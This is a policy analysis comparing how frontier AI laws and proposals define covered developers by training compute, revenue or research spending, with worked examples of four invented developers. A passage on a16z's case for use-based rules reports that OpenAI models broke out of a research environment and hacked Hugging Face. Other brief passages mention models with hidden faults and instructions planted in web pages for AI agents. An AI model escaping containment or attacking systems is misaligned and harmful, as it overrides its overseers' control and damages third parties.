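The July version of SB 53 would have given this power to California's Attorney General, whose office could have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation by January 2027 and every year after that. If the office adopted no regulation, the existing definition would have stayed in force. The office could not have used the power to cover developers that had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General thought such developers were dangerous, the office would have had to send a proposal to the legislature.

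The September amendments removed the power. The Department of Technology now only recommends changes, and the legislature decides whether to make them. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department must aim the definitions at models and developers at the frontier, and the large tier at "well-resourced" developers. It must also follow a federal definition as far as that fits the law's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the department would have to consider recommending that California adopt the act's thresholds.

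The amended RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules. Cooley mentions a power to consider additional reporting and publication requirements, but none to change the compute or revenue thresholds. Under the June federal draft, the director of the government's AI standards centre would have made yearly recommendations to Congress from 2028, much as in California.

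The FRONTIER Act goes further than any of these by letting a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise, but not lower, the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

This limit fits badly with the criteria the official must apply. Under those criteria, the thresholds should cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of inflation, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Inflation and cheaper hardware push more companies past a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, and that is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the Under Secretary concluded that models of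 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the law.

The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies that an official could not extend the law to them without a vote. The drawback is that an official can raise a threshold that is too low but cannot lower one that is too high. Raising the compute threshold would also narrow the emergency power, because the Secretary may suspend only frontier models. The European Commission has more flexibility, since it can designate individual models below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

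### Four developers under each rule

Four invented developers show how differently the tests work:

- **Developer A** has $10 billion in yearly revenue, spends $12 billion a year on AI, and has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations.
- **Developer B** has no revenue, spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, using $300 million worth of computing.
- **Developer C** has $2 billion in yearly revenue, of which $50 million comes from AI. It spends $200 million a year on AI and has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations.
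- **Developer D** has $30 million in yearly revenue, spends $40 million a year on AI, and has distilled another company's frontier model for $8 million.

The table assumes that none of the developers has affiliates, that all their AI spending counts as research spending, that their yearly figures have been the same for three years, and that they all offer their models in Europe. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, written for the Carnegie Endowment, counts only research spending, and the table uses a threshold of $1 billion a year for it. "Full" means that the developer is in the main or highest tier, and "light" means that it has only the lowest tier's duties.

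| Rule | Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost | Full | Full | Exempt | Exempt |
| SB 53, July 2025 amendments | 10^26 and $100 million in revenue | Full | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| SB 53 as enacted | 10^26, with full duties above $500 million in revenue | Full | Light | Exempt | Exempt |
| RAISE Act, original | 10^26 and $100 million in compute cost, or distilled from such a model; $100 million in total compute cost | Full | Full | Exempt | Exempt |
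| RAISE Act, amended | Same as SB 53 as enacted | Full | Light | Exempt | Exempt |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Full | Full | Full | Depends on its compute |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | 10^26 and $50 million in revenue, with full duties above $500 million | Full | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26, with higher tiers for revenue and AI spending together | Full (very large) | Light | Exempt | Exempt |
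| Anthropic, July 2025 | About $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in R&D or capital spending; no compute figure | Full | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading | Exempt |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 10^25, and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Full | Full | Exempt | Exempt |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | $1 billion in research spending | Full | Full | Exempt | Exempt |

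American rules differ in how they treat Developer B. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act cover it because of what it paid for computing, while Anthropic's 2026 test and the Carnegie example cover it because of its research budget. Every rule that sets a revenue threshold for full duties exempts B from them. Under the June federal draft, B has no duties, even though its model used twice the compute that defines a frontier model.

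The FRONTIER Act comes closer than SB 53 to fully covering B. B has spent $4.5 billion on AI in three years, more than four times the large tier's spending requirement, and falls short only on revenue. Once its sales pass $50 million in total, it becomes a large developer at the start of the next month. It then has 90 days to publish a safety framework, or until a year after enactment if that is later. Under SB 53, its sales would have to pass $500 million in a single calendar year.

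The ambiguity in Anthropic's 2025 figures matters for B and C. B exceeds only the spending figure. C exceeds only the revenue figure, and does so only if its income from outside AI counts.

Developer C's $2 billion in revenue makes no difference under the American statutes and bills as long as its model is trained with less than 10^26 operations. If its next model takes 1.5 × 10^26, California and New York would impose full duties on C, because they count revenue from everything a company sells. The FRONTIER Act would put C in the lowest tier, because it has spent only $600 million on AI in three years. Anthropic's 2026 test would still exempt C, because its AI revenue and research spending are both too low.

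Only the European rule might cover Developer D, and whether it does depends on the price D paid per operation. At the price B paid, $8 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, roughly half the European threshold. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, it buys about 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

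## The case for covering companies by research spending

In July 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a test based only on how much a company spends on AI research, with no minimum for training compute or revenue. The Carnegie Endowment published their paper on the same day as Anthropic's first proposal. Ball, a policy writer, had by then joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar.

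Ball and Ramakrishnan think that because so little is known about the risks of frontier AI, a law's main job, at least for now, is to help the public and the government learn about them. Such a law has to cover the risks wherever they might arise, and they argue that many do not arise from any single model.

### Risks that belong to the company

A rule based only on the properties of models would miss failures in how a developer operates. A developer might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent such sabotage.

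Other risks come from how a developer combines a model with other models, staff, or software. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable AI agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. The two might be dangerous together even if each looks safe alone. A developer might also use a model internally to trade on financial markets, and the danger would depend partly on the staff and software around it. Or it might let a model with hidden faults train new models and monitor security, which could spread the faults through the company.

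If rules apply to companies, lawmakers also don't need to define a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one must specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they have found in anything they are training, storing or running. Between those reports, companies would disclose any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

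These are good arguments for company-wide duties, but they support a company-based threshold only indirectly, because a law can use training compute to pick out developers and then regulate everything they do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law would bring many of the same benefits, and say it could be a sensible intermediate step. A law with a spending threshold can also still have duties built around models. The FRONTIER Act sorts developers partly by spending, but the U.S. House text requires the safety framework to apply to each frontier model. Its security item mentions only model weights, so a developer could comply and still leave a valuable training method poorly guarded.

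### Why they chose spending

The argument for a spending threshold is that research spending changes slowly and is easy to understand. Ball and Ramakrishnan think techniques change too fast for a compute threshold to keep up, whereas the companies at the frontier and their budgets change more slowly. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies. Most legislators and many regulators are generalists, who can understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

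A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups automatically and leaves a small regulator with few companies to watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast this with regulating how people use AI, as Texas's HB 1709 would have done. That 2025 bill would have required impact assessments from many businesses. They argue that an employer could have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

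The claim about stability is a prediction, and the paper gives no figures on how fast research budgets have grown. If budgets keep rising, more companies will pass a fixed dollar threshold, just as cheaper chips push more of them past a fixed compute threshold. Lawmakers would at least spot the problem more easily, since noticing that a test meant for ten companies now covers forty takes no technical knowledge.

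### The $1 billion test

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute defines a covered developer as any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered research in the prior calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research is any activity intended to develop or train advanced AI models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better.

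The word "plans" matters because dangerous abilities may appear during training, before a company has released anything. Suppose a start-up spent $100 million last year, raises $3 billion in January and budgets $1.5 billion for research this year. A test based on last year's spending would exempt the start-up until the following January, by which time it might already have trained and released its model. The sample statute would cover the start-up as soon as it made the plan.

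The statute does not specify what evidence would prove a company's planned spending. A regulator could ask for the board's budget or signed computing contracts, but a company might budget $950 million and then overspend. That would delay its coverage by at most a year, because its actual spending would count the following January. A company that plans to spend $1.2 billion but spends only $700 million would have a year of unnecessary duties, though it could probably afford them.

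Ball and Ramakrishnan do not insist on these details. Lawmakers could change the amount, count only spending on computing, or accept either kind of spending. They could also combine spending with a compute condition, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### Companies with nothing to sell

Shortly after California enacted SB 53, Ball gave a real example of a company that a revenue test misses. In *Be It Enacted*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he pointed to Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and intends to release no product until it has built "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. While the company keeps to that plan, a revenue test exempts it, however powerful its models become. Ball thinks the public has an obvious interest in knowing how such a company handles the risks.

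The lighter duties in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do little to address risks from models that small developers use only internally. A small developer must publish a report only when it releases a model, which under the FRONTIER Act means giving a third party access. A company that keeps its models to itself would have to report safety incidents but might never publish anything. Only large developers must regularly disclose risks from internal use.

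Along with the post, Ball (2025) drafted a federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, with a different spending test. It would require a safety framework from any developer that, together with its affiliates, had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over the preceding 36 months. This threshold is much lower than $1 billion a year. A company that spends a steady $400 million a year would never reach the Carnegie threshold but would reach this one in two and a half years. Ball does not explain the change in the post.

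The draft also drops planned spending. A newly covered developer has 120 days to publish its framework after its audited accounts first show that it has passed the threshold. If the start-up with the $1.5 billion budget spends evenly, it passes $1 billion in August. If its auditors finish the year's accounts the following March, the framework is due in July, 18 months after the Carnegie test would have covered the company. Audited accounts are harder to dispute than plans, but waiting for them loses most of the early warning.

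Ball's draft uses a separate test to decide which developers must publish a document describing how their models should behave. The duty applies to developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and products that minors might foreseeably use. Ball expects Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, to meet the user test but not the spending test. Safe Superintelligence, which has no public product, would meet only the spending test.

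### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates many financial companies as companies, with rules that depend on features such as size, but it regulates drugs product by product. They explain that financial products change quickly, while drug development is slow and changes little from year to year. A bank also provides its services continuously, so a failure inside the bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A drugmaker usually cannot make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory.

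They think frontier AI is more like banking. Hundreds of millions of people and businesses may depend on one system, while attackers look for ways around its safeguards or plant instructions in web pages for AI agents to read. The developer has to monitor and repair the system for as long as people use it.

The comparison works well for a model that runs on its developer's own servers. It works less well for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair or recall the copies. In that respect the model is more like a drug that has already shipped, although users can also modify it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), which discusses the Carnegie proposal, treats rules for companies as a foundation that needs other rules on top, partly because those rules work poorly for open-weight models and for development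 spread across many organisations.

The comparison with banks also supports counting users rather than research spending, the measure Ball and Ramakrishnan chose. A bank's assets roughly indicate how much damage its failure would do. Research spending shows how hard a company is trying to build better AI, but not how many people rely on what it has already built. For a widely used system that might fail everywhere at once, the number of users seems a better measure. Safe Superintelligence has no users, so the case for covering it has to rest on what it might build or fail to protect, and the comparison with banks adds little to that case.

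Financial law also uses criteria other than company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge in a note that other laws, such as consumer protection rules, govern particular financial products. US regulators can also designate individual nonbank financial companies for closer supervision. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which applies ideas from financial supervision to AI, cites 2023 guidance on these designations and a new proposal from March 2026. The Carnegie sample statute gives regulators no similar power, so they could not use it to cover a dangerous company that spends $300 million a year.

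Others have since borrowed from finance mainly for ideas about how to supervise companies. An article in Lawfare sets out how to build a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body that answers to a government supervisor and whose rules have the force of law. The Cato Institute cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American securities firms, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with an industry. The Lawfare design would bind all frontier developers, so it still needs a threshold to define them.

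### Objections to a spending test

A research spending threshold requires a rule for which costs count as AI research. Ball's draft uses standard American accounting rules and includes spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, such as data, staff and contractors, but not general overhead. The word "predominantly" leaves room for dispute. If a company uses a computing cluster for research 55 percent of the time and to serve customers otherwise, the whole cost might count, while at 45 percent perhaps none of it would. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that cost measures other than training compute are hard to calibrate across different developers.

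Yearly research spending has an advantage over the cost of training one model because it includes the money spent on repeated work and abandoned branches. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that if developers are allowed to leave out such work, they can hide much of what went into a model.

A law could require a company that does not publish its research budget to certify its spending to a regulator in confidence. The government would then know whether the law covers the company, but the public would not. This uncertainty would mostly affect companies near the threshold, since nobody doubts that the largest developers spend more than $1 billion a year.

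A gross revenue threshold carries a greater risk of covering large firms from other industries than the Carnegie definition, which counts only spending on research aimed at general-purpose AI. A carmaker's spending on self-driving software would not count under that definition. If the carmaker spent $1 billion on general-purpose models, the law would have good reason to cover it. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on any kind of AI, including self-driving software, but it would still exclude the carmaker unless it had also trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations.

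The objection that efficient developers spend less is harder to answer. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving AI models one by one before release, warns that better algorithms will weaken a fixed compute threshold. They would weaken a spending threshold too, because a developer that needs less compute needs less money. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite these efficiency gains against compute thresholds, and add that AI systems may soon find even more efficient designs. They defend a company-based test on the grounds that the most advanced developers will still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They concede that those rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier.

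A company can also make someone else's model more capable without training its own. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes a coding assistant that is much more capable than the model inside it, and argues that the assistant's maker should take some responsibility for the risks. That company might spend only a few million dollars on research, far below any of the proposed thresholds.

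### Who has taken up the idea

The FRONTIER Act's large tier has the same threshold as Ball's draft, $1 billion over 36 months with affiliates included. The sponsors may well have borrowed the test, since both the amount and the period match, although the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) doesn't mention Ball. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Representative Obernolte's office, cosponsor Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with helping to improve on the June draft.

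In the same release, Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill for tying coverage to large investments in AI research. He did not mention its revenue condition, which keeps a company like Safe Superintelligence out of the large tier. Anthropic's 2026 framework is closer to what Ball wanted, because a developer that meets its compute condition can qualify for coverage on research spending alone.

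## The case for exempting companies by revenue

A spending test covers a company that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing. Start-up investors think the law should exempt such companies and that revenue is the better measure. Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, made the fullest case for a revenue test in May 2025, before Anthropic or Ball and Ramakrishnan had published their proposals.

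The firm has money at stake, because rules that slow down AI start-ups could make its investments worth less. Appenzeller invests in these companies and sits in on their board meetings, as he tells Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, recorded after SB 53 became law. But that work also lets him see from the inside how small AI companies react to new rules.

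### Why a large training bill does not mean a large company

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) say lawmakers often ask them how to keep a bill from covering start-ups, which their firm calls "Little Tech". Some bills exempt developers whose models are cheap to train. Appenzeller and Perault object that training costs are a poor guide to an AI company's size. A company that puts up an expensive building is probably large, but a new AI company may have to spend heavily on training before it has anything to sell, using money that investors gave it for that purpose.

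Appenzeller says a typical start-up might have seven people, most of them with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. It spends much of its investors' money on computing. He says that some start-ups his firm backs reached $100 million in training costs within their first year. Any company building a competitive language model would eventually spend that much, though $100 million would be a lot for a music model. A threshold based on training costs would therefore cover the start-ups trying to compete with Google and OpenAI. Appenzeller and Perault fear that this would leave the most advanced work to a few large companies.

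Supporters of a revenue threshold think revenue separates large companies from small ones more reliably than spending does. A company with large sales has finished a product, released it and found customers, and it has income to spend on lawyers and auditors. Appenzeller thinks most companies become organised enough to handle the rules at around $500 million in annual revenue, when they need legal and accounting staff anyway.

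He also expects a revenue threshold to go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because only inflation erodes it. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $370 million in today's money. Over the same period, the price trend that Heim and Koessler cite would make computing about 27 times cheaper.

This comparison leaves out how fast AI companies are growing. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. If other companies' revenue grows even a fraction as fast, many will pass $500 million long before inflation matters. But those companies will have become bigger, while a company can pass a compute threshold just because chips got cheaper.

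### Whose costs count

The most technical part of the argument for a revenue threshold concerns models that several companies build together. One company may do the pre-training, another may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and a third may improve it through reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs. Suppose Developer B spends $40 million on pre-training and Developer A spends $10 million on fine-tuning the result. A law with a cost threshold has to specify whether A's model cost $10 million or $50 million.

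If the law counts both, A may be unable to work out the total. A can download an open-weight model without learning what it cost to train, and the model's developer may not know either if it also started from someone else's model. Other products combine models from several developers, for example by using one model to choose the best answer from several others.

Appenzeller and Perault illustrate the problem with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a distilled model. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on its V3 model to produce reasoning traces, which are worked answers that show each step. It then selected about a million of them and used them to fine-tune Llama, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The cost depends on what the law counts:

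- The final training run probably cost less than $1,000.
- The research that produced the traces very likely cost millions of dollars.
- All of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research and development probably cost close to $1 billion.

These figures, and the claim that up to 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before the final run, are the two men's own estimates. A rough calculation supports the first figure. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. If each trace had 1,000 tokens, the run would have taken about 4.2 × 10^20 operations and cost about $290 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. With 5,000 tokens per trace, it would have cost about $1,500. The $1 billion figure is much harder to check because it depends on how much of the two companies' research is counted.

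A threshold of $100 million would exempt this model if the law counted only the cost of the final training run, and cover it if the law counted all development costs. Counting only the final run would let a developer build a capable model while reporting almost no cost. Counting everything would add Meta's research spending to a start-up's total, and would penalise distillation and the use of open-weight models, which make it cheaper for new companies to compete.

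This is a problem for any test based on a model's cost, but it affected the bills of the time less than the two men suggest. They warn that research costs would push many start-ups over $100 million, but SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act counted only computing costs. The original RAISE Act's $100 million total also exempted small companies that used distillation.

A company-wide spending test mostly avoids the puzzle of how to divide the cost of a finished model between companies. In the example, A reports the $10 million it spent and B reports its $40 million. The puzzle is therefore a good reason to measure companies instead of models, but it does not show that revenue is a better measure than research spending.

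### Where the investors and Anthropic disagree

Kahn reports that in August 2026 Amodei said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help their smaller competitors, citing exemptions based on revenue and training spending. Amodei was responding to the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised him on a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. Sacks has long accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Exempting small companies partly addresses that charge, but it doesn't help competitors above the threshold.

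A revenue exemption is a16z's second choice. Perault said the most common criticism of the May post was that it proposed exempting start-ups from bad rules instead of proposing good ones, and he thought this was fair. He and Appenzeller would prefer laws against harmful uses of AI, which small companies would also have to obey. Appenzeller gives the example of image generators, nearly all of which filter out child sexual abuse material because the law already bans it, whichever model produced it. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* recommends the same approach to state lawmakers, partly because state rules on model development might be unconstitutional if they burden interstate commerce too heavily.

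Their preference for rules on use is easier to defend if models are not very dangerous before anyone uses them. Models have become more capable since Appenzeller said, in the conversation with Perault, that they could work alone for a few hours at most, on very simple tasks, and could not really innovate. Kahn reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A law on how customers use AI would not have applied, because the incident happened during research.

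Appenzeller is more convincing when he argues that a large model is not necessarily dangerous. A developer can fine-tune a small model to be good at a single subject, such as rockets. But this also counts against a revenue exemption, since a small company could build such a model.

The two sides' initial figures also differed widely. In the May post, Appenzeller and Perault suggested that lawmakers might use a threshold from bills aimed at very large platforms. They cited a $550 billion cutoff in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a congressional bill on market power, and a $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal. They thought a Colorado proposal to exempt only companies with less than $5 million in revenue would cover too many start-ups.

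Even the Texas figure is a thousand times the example Anthropic gave in July 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $65 billion a year, so a frontier transparency law with the Texas threshold would have exempted one of the main developers it was meant to cover. Appenzeller later described $500 million as roughly the right level for most companies, which is also the revenue figure in Anthropic's 2026 framework.

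The disagreement about spending is deeper. The May post predates the $1 billion research tests, but it rejects treating a company as large because it spends a lot on training. The same reasoning would rule out the part of the Anthropic framework that covers developers based on research spending alone. But the example of seven people around a table poorly describes a company that spends $1 billion a year on research. Such a company has ten times the budget that worried Appenzeller and Perault, and it can probably afford a compliance team.

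### What revenue leaves out

A company usually starts earning revenue after it has built its model. Appenzeller thinks regulation should begin when revenue does, because there is a product whose effects people can discuss. This reasoning works for harm to customers but less well for a safety framework, which also covers how a developer protects its model's weights from theft. A thief could take the weights before the first sale, and some well-funded developers may have no sales for years.

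A company also doesn't need revenue to pay for compliance. A start-up that spends $100 million on training in its first year could set aside another $1 million for lawyers and safety staff. Appenzeller's better argument is that start-ups are short of people and time. If a few researchers have to stop and write an impact assessment, or find an outside firm to do it, a competitor may overtake them. How much this matters depends on how much work the duties involve, and SB 53 requires only basic reports from small frontier developers.

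Revenue can also overstate what a company can afford. Appenzeller and Perault acknowledge that a young company with substantial sales may still need nearly all its money to develop its product.

Counting all of a company's revenue, rather than only its revenue from AI, also raises a question of fairness. Developer C from the earlier comparison earns only $50 million of its $2 billion in revenue from AI, but it would have full duties in California and New York if it trained a model above 10^26 operations. A start-up with $400 million in revenue, all from AI, would have only the light duties for a model of the same size, although it earns eight times as much from AI.

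Whether this is unfair depends on the reason for the exemption. If the aim is to spare companies that cannot afford to comply, gross revenue is a reasonable measure, because C can pay its lawyers with money from any part of its business. If revenue is meant to show that a company's AI has succeeded in the market, only revenue from AI makes sense. Appenzeller and Perault give both reasons and do not say which kind of revenue they mean.

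A test based on AI-derived revenue can be unfair in a different way. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions has to count all of that income, while a competitor that offers a similar chatbot free to keep people using its other products might count very little. The research spending test in the Anthropic framework would still cover the competitor if its research budget were large enough.

### Start-ups approaching $500 million

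In July 2026, Maxwell Zeff of WIRED asked Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with US state and local governments, about the $500 million revenue threshold. Fernandez said it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold." Zeff countered that a few promising start-ups might soon meet it, and named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral. Each has raised billions of dollars, though all have far less revenue than Anthropic or OpenAI.

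The article gives no revenue figures for the three companies, and money from investors does not count towards a revenue threshold. Safe Superintelligence is an odd example because it is deliberately delaying sales.

a16z has a better example. Appenzeller described a company, which he did not name, that said publicly that it had reached an annual run rate of $500 million about 15 months after it began selling its product. It had tens of employees at the time. A start-up can therefore reach the figure that Fernandez found hard to imagine, and very quickly.

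Perault complained that SB 53 would put such a company in the same category as Google. This is true only if the company has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and neither man says whether it has. A company that builds a popular product on someone else's model could earn billions without having to publish a safety framework.

A run rate, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, also differs from the revenue counted under SB 53, which is total sales in the previous calendar year. Suppose a company starts selling in January and its monthly sales rise steadily, reaching a $500 million run rate in March of the following year. Its sales total about $217 million in the first calendar year and $617 million in the second, so the full duties begin in January of the third. The company therefore has about nine months after reaching the run rate to hire a lawyer and write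 a safety framework.

Perault agreed that it was fair to expect a company with $500 million in revenue to employ a general counsel and pay outside firms, though he still thought it would cope less well than Google. His concern matters more when the duties are heavier. The June 2026 federal draft would have required large developers with revenue above $500 million to undergo independent audits every six months, according to *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026).

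A sudden increase in duties at a revenue threshold may also discourage growth. On a Lawfare podcast, Perault agreed that a start-up might limit its growth to stay below a threshold. The effect is probably small at $500 million, since few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework, but it could matter more for a company considering a merger.

Zeff thought Anthropic could have made a more defensible argument than the one Fernandez gave. He wrote that any company large enough to develop a powerful model should follow the same rules, because the technology carries the same risks. On that view, no start-up should be excused because of its revenue, whether it has passed $500 million or earns little.

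## The case for keeping training compute in the test

A threshold based on training compute would treat companies as Zeff wanted, because a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train would count the same whether a start-up or Google trained it. Heim and Koessler made the first full case for such thresholds in 2024, arguing that compute was the best measure then available for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention.

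### Why compute is useful

The argument starts from scaling laws, which researchers found by comparing models of different sizes. As developers use more training compute, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls by a roughly predictable amount. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, and people rely on them more, so their failures matter more.

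Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

The case for keeping training compute in the test depends heavily on practical advantages. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a developer can estimate the total with simple arithmetic. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. If Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount for leading models at the time, the total is about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates 3.8 × 10^25. Meta could have made this estimate before training began, in time to tighten its security.

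Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler think this makes compute fairly robust, though a developer might still undercount it.

Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that training compute also helped governments oversee AI developers. While larger training runs were the main way to build better models, regulators could track chips and electricity to see who was building those models. They could also roughly predict how good the next model would be and focus on a few big companies.

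The claim that outsiders can check compute is weaker in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that threshold rules rely on figures developers report themselves, which the governments it studied have no independent technical means of checking. Epoch AI thinks training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53's threshold falls inside that range, so an outsider could not tell whether the law counts Opus 4 as a frontier model. Auditors already check company revenue every year, so for now a revenue test is easier to verify.

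### A filter for closer inspection

Heim and Koessler want training compute to be used to select models for a closer look, and better evidence to be used to decide what happens next. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which the agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and makes a fuller assessment only if it does.

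They propose, as a general rule, that a crude measure of risk should trigger only duties that are easy to meet and that a developer can later drop, such as notifying the government or testing the model. Demanding or permanent duties need a better measure, such as the results of those tests. They make an exception for precautions like stronger security, which can start at the compute threshold if the developer may relax them once the model proves safe. Many AI laws should not use compute at all, since a hiring tool of any size can discriminate.

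By this standard, compute is a reasonable trigger for a transparency law, which mostly requires documents, but a poor one for a ban on release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is consistent with this distinction because the Secretary of Commerce must also find an imminent catastrophic risk.

Where to put the compute threshold depends on how cautious lawmakers want to be. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. The American threshold of 10^26 covered only models beyond that frontier, while the European threshold of 10^25 also covered the best existing models. They described any threshold below 10^25 as very cautious and the most likely to cover harmless models.

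If leading models use about 10^27 operations, as EconoTimes reports, 10^26 is now at the lower edge of the frontier and 10^25 is well below it. On its own, Anthropic's June 2026 compute condition would therefore be very cautious.

### California's advice on thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, agrees that compute works best as a first filter, but is less enthusiastic about it. It sorts thresholds into four families and gives an example of each from another field:

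- Properties of the developer, such as its headcount or revenue. Workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs.
- The cost of development, which in this scheme includes training compute. The comparison is with a clean air programme that requires permits for facilities emitting more than a set tonnage of pollutants.
- Properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Children's products must similarly pass laboratory tests for lead.
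- The model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The working group advised against using training compute alone, because models that produce text, images or video need very different amounts of it and because it doesn't measure how widely people use a model. But the group thought compute might still be the most attractive of the cost measures.

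The group was more critical of company-based tests, calling generic ones "generally undesirable" for AI. A threshold based on headcount could cover established firms from other industries but miss Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which are small by some conventional measures. The group found tests of risk and impact more promising, but experts did not agree on which evaluations to trust, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it.

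The group also received more than 60 responses to a draft of its report. People who commented on compute disagreed about whether to keep it as a measure, but they all acknowledged that it had significant flaws. The final report recommends that lawmakers provide a way to change the measure as well as the threshold.

### Reasoning and later training

Developers can now make a model more capable without a larger training run. A reasoning model uses extra compute on each question, for example by working through a problem at length or by trying several answers and choosing one. Laws that count only training compute do not count this extra compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that once needed 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model did enough extra work when answering. These figures are illustrative, but they show how far below the threshold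 such a model could be.

Caputo made a broader version of this objection in early 2025. He cited reports that several leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, and argued that a law tied to scale could lose its effect just as risks from other methods grew. That has not happened so far. Developers added reasoning but also kept making their training runs larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, charts updated in November 2026, shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020.

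Many reasoning models also start from a large model that a compute threshold would cover anyway. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1 probably did. But the objection holds for small versions like o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, which Epoch AI thinks probably used less than 10^25 operations, below even the European threshold.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that includes both kinds of computing:

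score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(computing used to answer)

The weights a and b reflect how much each kind of compute contributes to performance. If they are equal, a model with a tenth of the training compute gets the same score when it uses ten times as much compute to answer.

A threshold that counts inference compute probably tracks capability better but would be awkward in a law. Users can often choose how long a model works on a question, so the same model could be above the threshold for a hard problem and below it for an easy one. A law could use the highest setting the developer offers, but the developer may not know that setting before training, and users of an open-weight model could exceed it. Ansari still considers training compute useful for picking out models, and wants separate rules for how developers and cloud companies run them.

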